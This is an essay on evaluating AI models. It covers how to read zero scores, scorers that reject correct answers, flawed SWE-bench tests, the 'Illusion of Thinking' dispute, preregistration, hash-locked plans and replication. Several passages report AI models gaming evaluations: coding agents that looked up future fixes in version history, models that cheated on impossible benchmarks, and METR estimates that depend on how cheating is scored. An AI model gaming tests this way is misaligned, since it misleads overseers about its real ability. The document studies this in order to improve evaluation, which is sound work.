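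The argument uses the same arithmetic as Decay World. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90% across three models, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. With five attempts per model, an evaluator would probably see two zeros and then a pass or two. The third model would seem to have gained a new ability, although accuracy per token rose by the same amount each time.

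Later work found jumps that this argument does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using both accuracy and the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. Both began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of prediction error, fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps could be genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

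A change from 0/5 to 3/5 between two versions of a model is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. Evaluators who recorded the parts can check whether those parts improved gradually.

### When the scorer rejects correct attempts

A scorer can also fail an attempt that meets the criterion. Let f be the share of correct attempts that the scorer wrongly fails. If the success rate is p, the evaluation records a pass at the rate p(1 − f), and the chance that n independent attempts all score as failures is

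(1 − p(1 − f))ⁿ

A configuration that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 1% chance of scoring 0/5 with a perfect scorer. If the scorer rejects half of correct attempts, the recorded rate is 30% and the chance of 0/5 rises to 17%. If it rejects nine in ten, the chance is 73%.

A scorer that rejects correct attempts also raises the upper bound on the success rate, p. After 0/5, the 45% bound applies to p(1 − f), so the bound on p is 45% divided by 1 − f. That is 56% if the scorer rejects a fifth of correct attempts and 75% if it rejects two fifths. If it rejects 55% or more, a score of 0/5 doesn't rule out any success rate.

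If f is 1, the scorer rejects every correct attempt. The formula then gives a probability of 1 for any n, so a thousand attempts would all score as failures whether or not the model could do the task. More repeats can't fix this and may make it worse, because a reader will trust 0/1,000 more than 0/5.

Scorer errors often follow this pattern on particular tasks. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, while the other tests are perfect. The average error rate is only 5%, but f is 1 on the broken tasks.

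The broken tasks also make up a disproportionate share of the zeros. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks are broken, and a model reliably solves 80% of the sound tasks and never solves the rest. It then scores zero on 19 sound tasks and 5 broken ones. If a better model solves 95% of the sound tasks, about half of its zeros come from broken tasks. Evaluators should therefore be more suspicious of zeros as models improve.

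### Broken tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software issues. Each issue comes with two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass after the issue is fixed. The second group checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A model's fix must pass all the tests in both groups, so this is also a composite criterion.

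OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a model had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, about 16% of the full benchmark, although there may be other flawed tests among the 362 problems outside the audit. If o3 had failed one of the flawed problems in all 64 runs, the usual formula would give an upper bound of 4.6% on how often o3 passes the tests, which could be far below how often it fixes the problem.

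In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark for overly specific tests and vague task descriptions. It kept 500 problems, but many such faults remained. An overly narrow test is easier to notice when a correct solution fails it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. The company later found serious flaws, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

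### Right answers in the wrong form

Scoring code can reject correct answers even in mathematics, where each question usually has one right answer. The code must first find the answer in the model's response and then decide whether it equals the reference answer, and it can go wrong at either step. Code that searches for an answer inside a box will find nothing if the model writes "so the result is 1/2", and code that compares text will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2".

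Such errors can affect one model much more than another. If a model never puts its answers in a box, f may be 1 for that model and close to 0 for a model that always does. The same difference will appear in each of five repeats and look like a difference in mathematical ability.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard that included hard mathematics problems. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the company said that the mathematics scoring had been broken and that it had rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. According to a summary with the same title by OnlyCoders (2025), formatting errors, poor extraction and faulty comparison of mathematical expressions caused correct answers to be scored as wrong.

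### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about whether zeros came from the model or the evaluation began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 samples per model at each size. They reported that accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size, and saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

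In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255 and ten take at least 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In both puzzles, an attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

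Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the design of the experiments had caused the collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the evaluation included such puzzles. It scored every answer to them as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers in Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed well below that size, and suggested that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen noted that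 the budget had not allowed enough trials for strong statistical evidence.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest of their results. Models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, though three pairs need only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help much.

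Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ten trials per puzzle. They asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the full answer never had to fit in one response, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved even one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the puzzle has few solutions.

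So Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Scores of zero on them were accurate, since nobody can solve them, but gave no information about the models. The output limit is a poor explanation for the failures at eight disks. Lawsen's program test is also compatible with the failures in writing out moves, because a model may know a procedure and still make mistakes when carrying out hundreds of steps. Whether such a model "can solve" Tower of Hanoi depends on the pass criterion.

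The all-or-nothing criterion explains some of the sharpness of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1, one of the tested models, solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely at each move, this would mean an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The same accuracy would give these results:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
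| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

At nine disks, there would be a 43% chance that all 25 attempts fail. A model whose accuracy per move had not changed could therefore appear to collapse between eight and nine disks.

This can't be the whole explanation. With 99.3% accuracy per move, failed eight-disk attempts would first go wrong at about move 93 on average, but Shojaee and colleagues report first errors at around move 40 or 50. They also found cases where a model failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. And if only the number of moves matters, a model that rarely makes a mistake in Tower of Hanoi should not fail at the fourth move of River Crossing. The models, all from the first half of 2025, had trouble with some of these puzzles, but a graph of pass rates makes the change look more sudden than it was.

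The 18.2% also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 had already collapsed at eight disks, so a zero under that setting would have been misleading about how the same model performs with ordinary sampling. The 18.2% also can't come from exactly 25 samples, because any share of 25 is a multiple of 4%. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out samples that did not follow the requested format. To calculate a bound for each zero, readers need to know how many samples remained.

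### Banned words that were not there

In Decay World, Zhang's two judges had to check whether a model's rules contained any banned word, such as "friction" or "damping". The GPT judge made mistakes that ordinary code would not. It sometimes quoted a banned word that appeared nowhere in the response, and sometimes flagged a word that did appear but was not on the list.

The two judges disagreed on 18 verdicts about the content of the Decay World responses. In 16 of these, the GPT judge made one of these two mistakes. It still agreed with the human auditor on six of the 18, so at least four of its verdicts were right for the wrong reason. A check that compares only the final verdicts would have missed those.

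Zhang suggests that the judge slipped from matching words to matching meanings. The list of banned words for Decay World was more than twice as long as the list for the F=mv world, and the observations described things slowing down without friction. Nearly any sensible rule about such a world is close in meaning to a banned word.

A program that searches the response for each quoted word would catch the invented quotations. Zhang points out that it would miss the more common mistake, which was quoting words that were in the response but had never been banned. Checking each quoted word against the list of banned words would catch many of those. Better still, evaluators can search for banned words with code and use a language model only for questions that require judgement.

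Choosing the better judge in advance would not have worked, because the judge the auditor sided with more often varied by world. Where the judges disagreed, the auditor sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases in the Aristotelian world but only 2 of 12 in the F=mv world. In Decay World, the auditor sided with the Claude judge in 12 of 18. These figures come from the first audited round in each world. The auditor did not review verdicts on which the judges agreed, so if both judges wrongly failed a correct response, the mistake stayed in the results.

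Even so, the banned-word mistakes can't explain the 0/15, because 14 of the 15 trials failed on the predictions. If every failure on the rules and the rewritten rules had been a scoring error, only Gemini's one trial with correct predictions would have passed, for a total of 1/15. Readers can check the numerical predictions with a calculator, since each follows from the loss of 1% per second.

### Checks to make before reporting a zero

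The most useful check is a positive control, in which the evaluator submits a known correct solution in the form a model would use and runs it through the same extraction, execution and scoring code. If it fails, a model that gave the same solution would have failed too, so the zero is not yet evidence about the model. An evaluator who tried to write such a solution for River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three would have discovered that none exists.

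One positive control is not enough, because it shows only that f is below 1. SWE-bench has one built in, since the original programmer's fix has to pass the tests. But a test may require a function name that the programmer chose and the task description never mentions, and then correct fixes that use a different name will fail.

Several correct solutions written in different ways are more informative, and the formula for observed zeros also applies when the scorer rejects none of them. If the scorer accepts five out of five independent correct solutions, it may still reject up to 45% of such solutions, at 95% confidence. If it accepts 14 out of 14, the upper bound on f, the share it rejects, is about 19%. For a model that scored 0/5, allowing for that 19% raises the upper bound on the success rate from 45% to 56%. The overall confidence is then at least 90%, because either bound could be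 wrong. The solutions should resemble what a model would write, because neat answers by the person who wrote the scoring code are not a random sample of correct answers.

The Decay World results partly substitute for a positive control. Each of the three stages had at least one passing trial, so no single stage was impossible to pass. The passes in the other two worlds don't help much, because Decay World had its own conditions, word list and predictions.

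Evaluators should also test the scorer on cases close to the line between pass and fail. A correct answer with an extra decimal place should pass, and a list of 255 moves with one illegal move should fail. Known-bad cases, such as an empty file or a fluent answer to a different question, should fail too. Without cases that should fail, an evaluator who loosens a strict scorer may make it accept wrong answers.

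A pass refutes the claim that a model can't do a task only if the pass is genuine. NIST warns that models can exploit loopholes in evaluations. It cites coding agents that looked up a project's future fixes in its version history, and an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks, where some leading models cheated in most cases. An evaluator who sees 1/5 after a row of zeros should read the successful attempt as carefully as the failures.

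With only five attempts, someone can read every transcript. They should look for where each attempt went wrong and compare that with the reason the scorer gave. A transcript may show a correct answer that the code failed to extract, or a model that stopped halfway after writing that the answer was getting too long. Reading also catches mistakes that two judges share. If the person reading finds a fault in the scorer, they should rescore every configuration in the comparison, because rescoring only the zeros can raise those scores but never lower them.

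Finally, evaluators need to separate infrastructure faults from failures by the model. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of the model's fix. If a server crashes during two of five attempts and the model fails the other three, the two crashed attempts provide no evidence about the model. The result is then 0/3, and the upper bound on the success rate is 63% instead of 45%.

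The rule for excluding an attempt must not depend on its result. If a crash excludes a failed attempt, the same kind of crash must exclude one that passed. An attempt that reaches a time or token limit still counts as a failure, because the limit is part of the configuration.

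## Fixing the pass criteria and the scoring code before the run

An evaluator who reads the transcripts of five failed attempts will often find one that arguably passed. The answer may be right except for its units, or a proof may skip a step that a generous reader would fill in. Accepting that attempt raises the observed share of successes from 0% to 20% and the upper bound on the success rate from 45% to 66%, and it refutes the claim that the configuration never succeeds. Even an honest evaluator can easily find reasons to accept or reject the attempt, depending on which result they hope for.

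Suppose 30% of attempts pass under a lenient reading of the criterion, and half of those also pass under a strict one. In about 28% of evaluations with five attempts, the strict reading gives 0/5 and the lenient reading gives at least one pass. In those evaluations, an evaluator who picks a reading after seeing the outputs can choose whether to report zero successes. Freezing the criterion and the scoring code means fixing and recording them before the first attempt that counts. The evaluator can still change them later, but readers can then see the change and what the result was without it.

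Freezing the pass criteria before the run guards against tightening them later as well as relaxing them. A team that wants to present its benchmark as unsolved may look much harder for faults in the one attempt that passed than in the four that failed. In the F=mv world, Zhang's check on organisation fails any set of more than 15 rules, though a limit of 14 or 18 would have been just as reasonable. Readers can accept an arbitrary limit if the evaluator set it before the trials.

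Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials in advance. Psychologists took up the practice, called preregistration, as they came to doubt many published findings. In a 2015 project that repeated a set of published studies, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on AI models need preregistration too, because trying another prompt takes seconds and costs pennies. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, although researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

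### One experiment run 2,430 ways

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring with 2,430 versions of one experiment, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

An anchoring index of zero means no effect, and human studies typically find 0.3 to 0.6. Across the 2,430 versions, the index ranged from strongly negative to more than 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. The researcher could even report matching results from three models of different families, which would look like a robustness check.

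Vaccaro presents this as an illustration rather than a study of anchoring. It doesn't show how often researchers search in this way. Some of the spread is probably real, since a model may anchor on one question and not on another. In that case, a result from one version is weak evidence about the others, and readers of an ordinary paper can't tell how many versions the researcher tried.

The same kind of search can produce a zero. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with each of fifteen prompts, and an evaluator makes five attempts with each. The chance that at least one prompt scores 0/5 is 99.7%. If the evaluator reports only one such prompt, the count is accurate, but the upper bound on the success rate rises from 45% to 68% after adjusting for the choice among fifteen prompts.

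Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is what makes the search so easy. Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the experiment, which some consider enough. For a cheap task, a rerun is often the best check on whether the reported prompt scores zero, but it can't reveal the fourteen prompts that the evaluator left out.

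### Pilots and controls

Evaluators should try the whole procedure on material that won't count, so that they find most faults before they freeze anything. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, retry rules and answer-reading code around a model. For the first, they ran a pilot on 700 items that they kept out of the main results.

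Even so, the pilot influenced the plan. Xu and Chen disclose that the pilot had already shown the direction of two of their four hypotheses. After seeing its figures, they twice changed the set of main comparisons for one of these hypotheses. Vaccaro's template for preregistration asks researchers to disclose this kind of information, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Readers need to know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts before registering one. Doing so is not misconduct, but the researcher may have registered the prompt that gave the expected result.

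Evaluators who build each task by hand have little separate material for a pilot. Piloting Decay World on the three tested models would show the evaluator how those models fail there, and the evaluator might then adjust the criteria to suit them. The evaluator could instead pilot the task on an older model that won't appear in the results, or build a second, similar world for practice.

The plan must also specify which attempt is the first to count. Suppose the success rate is 20%, and the evaluator makes six attempts but can discard any one of them afterwards as a test run. The evaluator can then report 0/5 about 66% of the time, instead of the 33% expected when the five counted attempts are fixed in advance, because if exactly one attempt passes, the evaluator can discard it.

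A pilot is the right time for positive controls and for cases that should fail. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, studied whether rewriting the unclear parts of a grading rubric makes model judges agree more. Before the main run, they gave each of their five judges 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. Two judges approved a reply that should have failed under a negatively worded criterion. The checks also led them to discover that one provider's batch service was ignoring the required output format. If they had found these faults after the main run, readers would have had reason to ask whether the results had prompted each repair.

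### What the plan should contain

Vaccaro asks for the exact model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4, and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Zhang's software checked that the version reported with each reply matched the one in the plan, and stopped if it didn't. This check catches a switch to another version, but not an unannounced change under the same version label.

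The plan should include the prompts word for word, along with the tools, sampling settings and limits on time and tokens. It should also give the number of attempts and a rule for adding more, such as continuing to 14 if the first five all fail. Vaccaro's template allows such stages if the plan states in advance what triggers each one.

If code does the scoring, the plan needs to include the code itself, because a description leaves room for interpretation. Zhang gave each numerical prediction an explicit range of acceptable answers, which leaves little to decide afterwards. If a model does the scoring, the plan needs to specify its exact version, prompt and settings, how many times it will score each attempt, and how to combine its verdicts. A human scorer should not know which configuration produced an attempt. The plan should also say when a person can overrule a model judge, as Zhang's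 plan did with its 25% limit on disagreement.

### Refusals, crashes and cheating

Some attempts end in a refusal, a crash or an answer that the scorer can't read. Vaccaro notes that researchers may exclude a refusal, retry it, fill in a value or count it as a separate category, and that this choice can change the results considerably. If every failed attempt gets one retry, a configuration with a 20% success rate will appear to pass 36% of the time.

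How to score a refusal depends on the claim being tested. For a user who needs the work done, a refusal is a failure. But it is poor evidence that the model can't do the task, because the model may not have tried. One reasonable rule is to count refusals as failures and report how many there were, so that readers interested in ability can recalculate the bound on the success rate without them.

In Xu and Chen's second study, the rented machine shut down partway through because the account had run out of money, and they continued on another machine with the same type of graphics processor. Their plan already had a rule for such a change. Following it, they repeated their check that batch size did not affect the outputs and reran 900 calls for each model. The new outputs matched the old ones token for token, so they kept the earlier results. They discarded the one evaluation that the shutdown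 had interrupted and ran it again from the start. Without a rule, they would have had to decide what to keep after seeing some of the results.

Han and Kim also had to resubmit one batch of 100 requests after their software stopped unexpectedly. The provider's records showed that it had never received the batch. That is a good reason to rerun a batch, because the records have nothing to do with the answers.

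Cheating is harder to classify. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest, so the scoring rule matters far more here than the ordinary uncertainty about a model's success rate.

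The same question can decide whether an evaluation of five attempts ends in a zero. Suppose four attempts fail and the fifth passes the tests by looking up the answer:

| Rule for the attempt that cheated | Result | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a pass | 1/5 | 66% |
| Count it as a failure | 0/5 | 45% |
| Exclude it | 0/4 | 53% |

Counting a cheating attempt as a pass is hard to defend if the claim is about doing the task. Counting it as a failure suits a user who needs honest work. Excluding it suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could succeed if it tried, since the attempt doesn't show this either way. An evaluator who hasn't chosen a rule before the fifth attempt finishes will know, when choosing, how each rule would affect the headline result.

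### Writing the conclusions first

The plan can also include the sentence that each result will allow. For five independent attempts, at 95% confidence, the sentences might be:

| Result | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0/5 | None of five attempts passed, and the configuration's success rate is below about 45%. |
| 1/5 | One of five attempts passed. The configuration can do the task, and its success rate is below about 66%. |
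| 5/5 | All five attempts passed, and the configuration's success rate is above about 55%. |
| 0/3, with two invalid attempts | None of three valid attempts passed, and the success rate is below about 63%. |

The table has no sentence saying that the configuration can't do the task, because no result from five attempts would support that claim. Evaluators who notice this while planning can look for other evidence or drop the claim. That is much harder once they have a striking result of zero successes and a draft title.

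Xu and Chen similarly set criteria in advance for comparing two ways of running a model. They would call one "not meaningfully worse" if the whole interval for the difference in accuracy lay above minus five percentage points. If the whole interval lay below that threshold, the claim would fail, and otherwise the result would be inconclusive. For one secondary comparison, they also fixed the wording in advance and limited how far they would interpret it.

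Under such rules, researchers sometimes can't claim a result they would have liked. Han and Kim had decided to count a rise in the judges' agreement as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 on their scale. On one of their three benchmarks, agreement rose by 0.027, with an interval that excluded zero before they corrected for multiple comparisons. They reported that the rise had not met the criterion.

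In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026) tested whether a Tamil language model was better than two earlier versions. They chose the candidate before generating any replies to 100 sealed prompts, and their rule required a model judge to clearly prefer it to both earlier versions. The net preference was 30 percentage points over the first version but only 3 over the second, with an interval from −12.5 to +18.5. They report that the candidate did not meet the joint criterion, but the abstract mentions only the 30 points. A plan that fixes the conclusions in advance should therefore cover the abstract too, so that a partial success does not look like a full one.

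Results outside the plan can still be worth reporting. Kumaresan and colleagues also tested whether worked examples would help their model with 40 reasoning problems. They had decided to count a gain of six problems, with a p-value below 0.05, as an improvement. The model went from 14 correct to 17, which fell short. On the 12 arithmetic word problems, it went from 3 correct to 11, so it had a net loss of five on the others. They label this breakdown as outside the rule. The arithmetic gain looks like a real effect, but dividing 40 problems into groups after the run gives several chances to find a gain that is due to luck.

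### How a lock works, and what it cannot prove

Evaluators can easily edit a plan on their own computer, so they record a hash of it. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Anyone who has the original string can therefore check whether the file has changed.

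Zhang wrote a plan for each round of trials, with the predictions, the criteria for every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the replies. Zhang put each file's hash in its header. The hash has to be calculated without the line that contains it, since adding that line changes the file. Zhang also tagged each plan in git, which stores successive versions of a project. A tag is a name attached to one saved version, and each version has a hash that depends on its contents and on the versions before it.

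After every later change to the project, software recalculated the plan's hash and compared it with the header. Changing even one character of the plan without updating the header would have made the check fail. Changing both together would have passed the check, but the edit would appear in the project's history and the file would no longer match the hash printed in the paper. When Zhang found a real flaw in a plan, the rule was to leave the old file untouched, make a new version with its own tag and hash, and flag the change in any results.

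Locking the plan also keeps a record of wrong predictions, which a paper could otherwise easily leave out. Zhang had expected models in Decay World to fail most often by assuming a hidden quantity, such as energy, that drains away. Eight trials failed at the stage of proposing rules, but only one of them failed for that reason.

However, this kind of lock doesn't prove when the plan was written. Git takes the date of each version from the author's computer, and the owner of a project can move tags or rewrite its history. The hashes in Zhang's paper show that the plans existed by the time the paper was published, after the trials. Nothing suggests that Zhang backdated anything, but readers have to take the order of events on trust.

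An outside party can supply the missing date. Han and Kim used a git tag and a SHA-256 hash much as Zhang did, and they state that this is self-registration, not an entry in an external registry. Xu and Chen recorded the time of each freeze to the minute or second, and for their fourth study they also registered the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Evaluators who want to keep a task secret so that it doesn't end up in training data can send an outside party only the hash, which reveals nothing useful about the task, and publish the matching file later.

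Even an outside timestamp can't show that nobody ran the evaluation earlier. An evaluator could make fifty attempts in private, write a plan around the results and then register it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to declare that they have not begun collecting data, which makes a false registration a more serious lie but doesn't prevent one. Testing a model released after registration gives better evidence, because nobody outside the developer could have tried the model before then. Xu and Chen credit a 2026 study by Thomas and colleagues with meeting this standard and acknowledge that their own studies don't.

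Locking each round also doesn't determine which round to treat as the main result. In the F=mv and Aristotelian worlds, Zhang locked and ran a first round, added the paragraph asking for a small, connected set of rules, and then locked and ran a second. The main scores, 6/15 in both worlds, come from the second rounds, where the new prompt raised the number of passes. Zhang discloses all of this. The scores therefore show how the models did with a prompt that Zhang had improved after seeing them fail. This is a sensible way to find out what the models can do, but the scores are a poor guide to how they do on a first try.

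The zero in Decay World comes from a single locked round that used the improved prompt from the start, so Zhang did not choose it over another result from the same world. But nobody revised the prompt after seeing how the models failed there. The passes in the other two worlds came after such a revision, which may explain part of the gap between 6/15 and 0/15.

The two Aristotelian plans are tagged v0.1 and v0.3, and Zhang's table of locks has no v0.2. That version may have been a draft that Zhang never ran, but readers can't tell from the table. Evaluators can avoid this doubt by listing every version, including abandoned ones, and saying whether any attempts used it.

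### Changes after the lock

Most plans run into something unforeseen, and Vaccaro accepts deviations if researchers disclose and justify them. The most useful record gives the date of each change, the reason for it, and what the researchers had already seen. Han and Kim publish such a record as a table. It shows, for example, that before the main run they raised one judge's output limit from 64 to 512 tokens, after the lower limit had cut off 9 of 90 pilot outputs.

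Another entry describes a criterion relaxed after a failure. To join the panel, a judge had to score each good item above its bad counterpart, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one pair the same score. Han and Kim then changed the rule to allow one tie, a change they call post hoc. They applied the new rule to 67 earlier sets of check results and found that it changed no other outcome. They were right to check, but this shows only that no other judge would have benefited, and the change still benefited the judge whose failure had prompted it.

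Xu and Chen treated a deviation in their fourth study much more strictly. They had not saved one set of hashes to the project before the first call of the replication stage, and they noted this only after they knew the results. They therefore downgraded every result of that study from a test of a hypothesis to a description. A lock persuades readers only if missing a step has consequences, even when the slip is clerical and, as here, does not change the estimates. Downgrading results after every missed step is also easier than arguing about which slips matter.

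The record for an evaluation with five attempts can be short. The evaluator might write in one line that the server crashed before the model's first reply in attempt 3, that they replaced the attempt under the rule for crashes, and that nobody had scored the other four at that point.

### A frozen rubric does not freeze the judge

Scoring code gives the same output the same verdict each time, at least if the software around it stays the same, but a model judge may not. Han and Kim had each judge score a sample of items three times with the same rubric and settings, then compared each item's scores in pairs. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 under the original rubric, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 24.6% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's, at temperature 0, differed in 2.2%.

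Their medical benchmark is closer to pass-or-fail scoring, because the judges only marked whether a reply met a criterion. With the original rubric, verdicts changed in 0% to 8.6% of pairs, depending on the judge. If each of five verdicts independently has an 8.6% chance of changing, rescoring the same five attempts has a 36% chance of changing at least one. The chance is probably much lower for five clearly wrong answers, since verdicts change mostly on borderline cases. But if one of the five is borderline, a score of zero may depend on which of the judge's scoring runs the evaluator used.

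Scoring each attempt several times helps, provided the plan says how many times and how to combine the verdicts. On a set of 50 everyday prompts, Kumaresan and colleagues had the judge score each answer three times and took the majority verdict. If a judge approves a borderline answer 20% of the time, that answer passes 10% of the time by a majority of three, but 49% of the time if any one approval in three is enough. An evaluator who keeps asking the judge again until the answer passes will eventually succeed, so the official scoring should be run only once, as planned.

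Extra judge passes are usually cheap. Han and Kim's main run cost $237 for well over 100,000 judge requests, so three verdicts on each of five attempts should cost very little unless the transcripts are extremely long. A bigger problem is that nobody can repeat the original scoring exactly if the provider withdraws or updates the judge. Evaluators should keep the raw outputs and every verdict, and a team that plans to compare models over several years may prefer an open-weight judge that it can store.

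### When the frozen rule turns out to be wrong

The strongest practical objection to freezing the criteria is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen some outputs. Shankar and colleagues described this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of people who used a tool for building automatic graders. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also changes their criteria, which the study calls criteria drift. For example, an evaluator whose rule is "the report must cite its sources" may not realise that the rule should require real sources until they see a report full of invented ones.

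Criteria drift is a good reason to run a long pilot and freeze the criteria late. Someone who has graded thirty practice outputs will have seen most of the surprises and can freeze a rule that reflects what they learned. If a task is so new that the criteria are still changing after the pilot, the evaluator can label the whole evaluation exploratory. Vaccaro accepts exploratory research in general, as long as researchers don't present it as a planned test.

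Some surprises will still turn up only in the attempts that count, and a frozen scorer can be wrong. Keeping a faulty score because it was in the plan would mislead readers, but replacing it without comment would lose the protection that freezing gave. Publishing both the frozen and corrected scores, with an explanation of the difference, avoids both problems. In their second study, Xu and Chen ran a stricter scorer alongside the frozen one. It changed one of 13 verdicts, from "holds" to "fails", so readers can see that only this verdict depends on which of the two scorers is used.

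A correction to the scoring code has to cover every configuration. Suppose three configurations score 0/5, 2/5 and 3/5, and the evaluator then finds that the scorer has been rejecting "0.5" where the reference answer is "1/2". Rescoring only the first configuration gives 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, so the third still leads. Rescoring all three might give 1/5, 4/5 and 3/5, which would put the second in the lead.

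Whether the frozen or the corrected score deserves more weight depends on the kind of fault. If the code treated 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, the corrected score is the better estimate, because nobody disputes that they are equal. If the change concerns how much detail a good answer needs, the frozen score should remain the main reported result, because reasonable people may disagree about the standard and the evaluator changed it after seeing which models would gain.

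If the correction reveals a genuine pass, the evaluator should withdraw any claim that the model can't do the task, whichever score is in the headline, and publish the transcript so that others can check it.

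## When a striking result should be replicated before it is reported

Evaluators who fix every criterion in advance can still report a zero that is pure luck if they test many configurations and write about the one that stands out. The best check is to replicate the result with a new set of attempts, planned after the finding and run under the same criterion and scorer.

### Lucky zeros in a large grid

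Suppose an evaluator tests 40 configurations five times each, and every configuration has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five attempts, so the expected number of 0/5 scores is 40/32, or 1.25. The chance of at least one is 1 − (31/32)⁴⁰, or 72%. A 5/5 is just as likely as a 0/5, and the chance that the results include both is 51%. One configuration would then seem never to work and another always to work, although all 40 are equally good.

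The same thing happens without a grid if forty teams each test one configuration and only the teams that see a zero publish.

A reader who knows that there were 40 configurations can correct for the selection by dividing the 5% allowance for error by 40. The upper bound on the success rate p then solves (1 − p)⁵ = 0.00125, which gives about 74%. So a 0/5 picked out of 40 rules out only success rates above 74%, and is still consistent with a rate of 50%.

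Fresh runs can restore a claim that a correction could only weaken. If the evaluator reruns the selected configuration and five new attempts all fail, those five alone give an upper bound of 45% on its success rate. This bound needs no correction because the evaluator chose the configuration before seeing the new results.

Replication also takes few extra attempts, because only the configurations with no successes need to be rerun. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 configurations five times each, and four can't do the task while the other 36 succeed half the time. The evaluator should expect about five configurations with no successes, and about one in five of those will be able to do the task. Running each of them five more times adds about 26 attempts to the original 200. Of the configurations that fail all ten attempts, fewer than 1% should be able to do the task. Five more attempts are enough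 here because the capable configurations succeed half the time. If they succeeded only 10% of the time, most of those with no successes would fail the next five attempts too.

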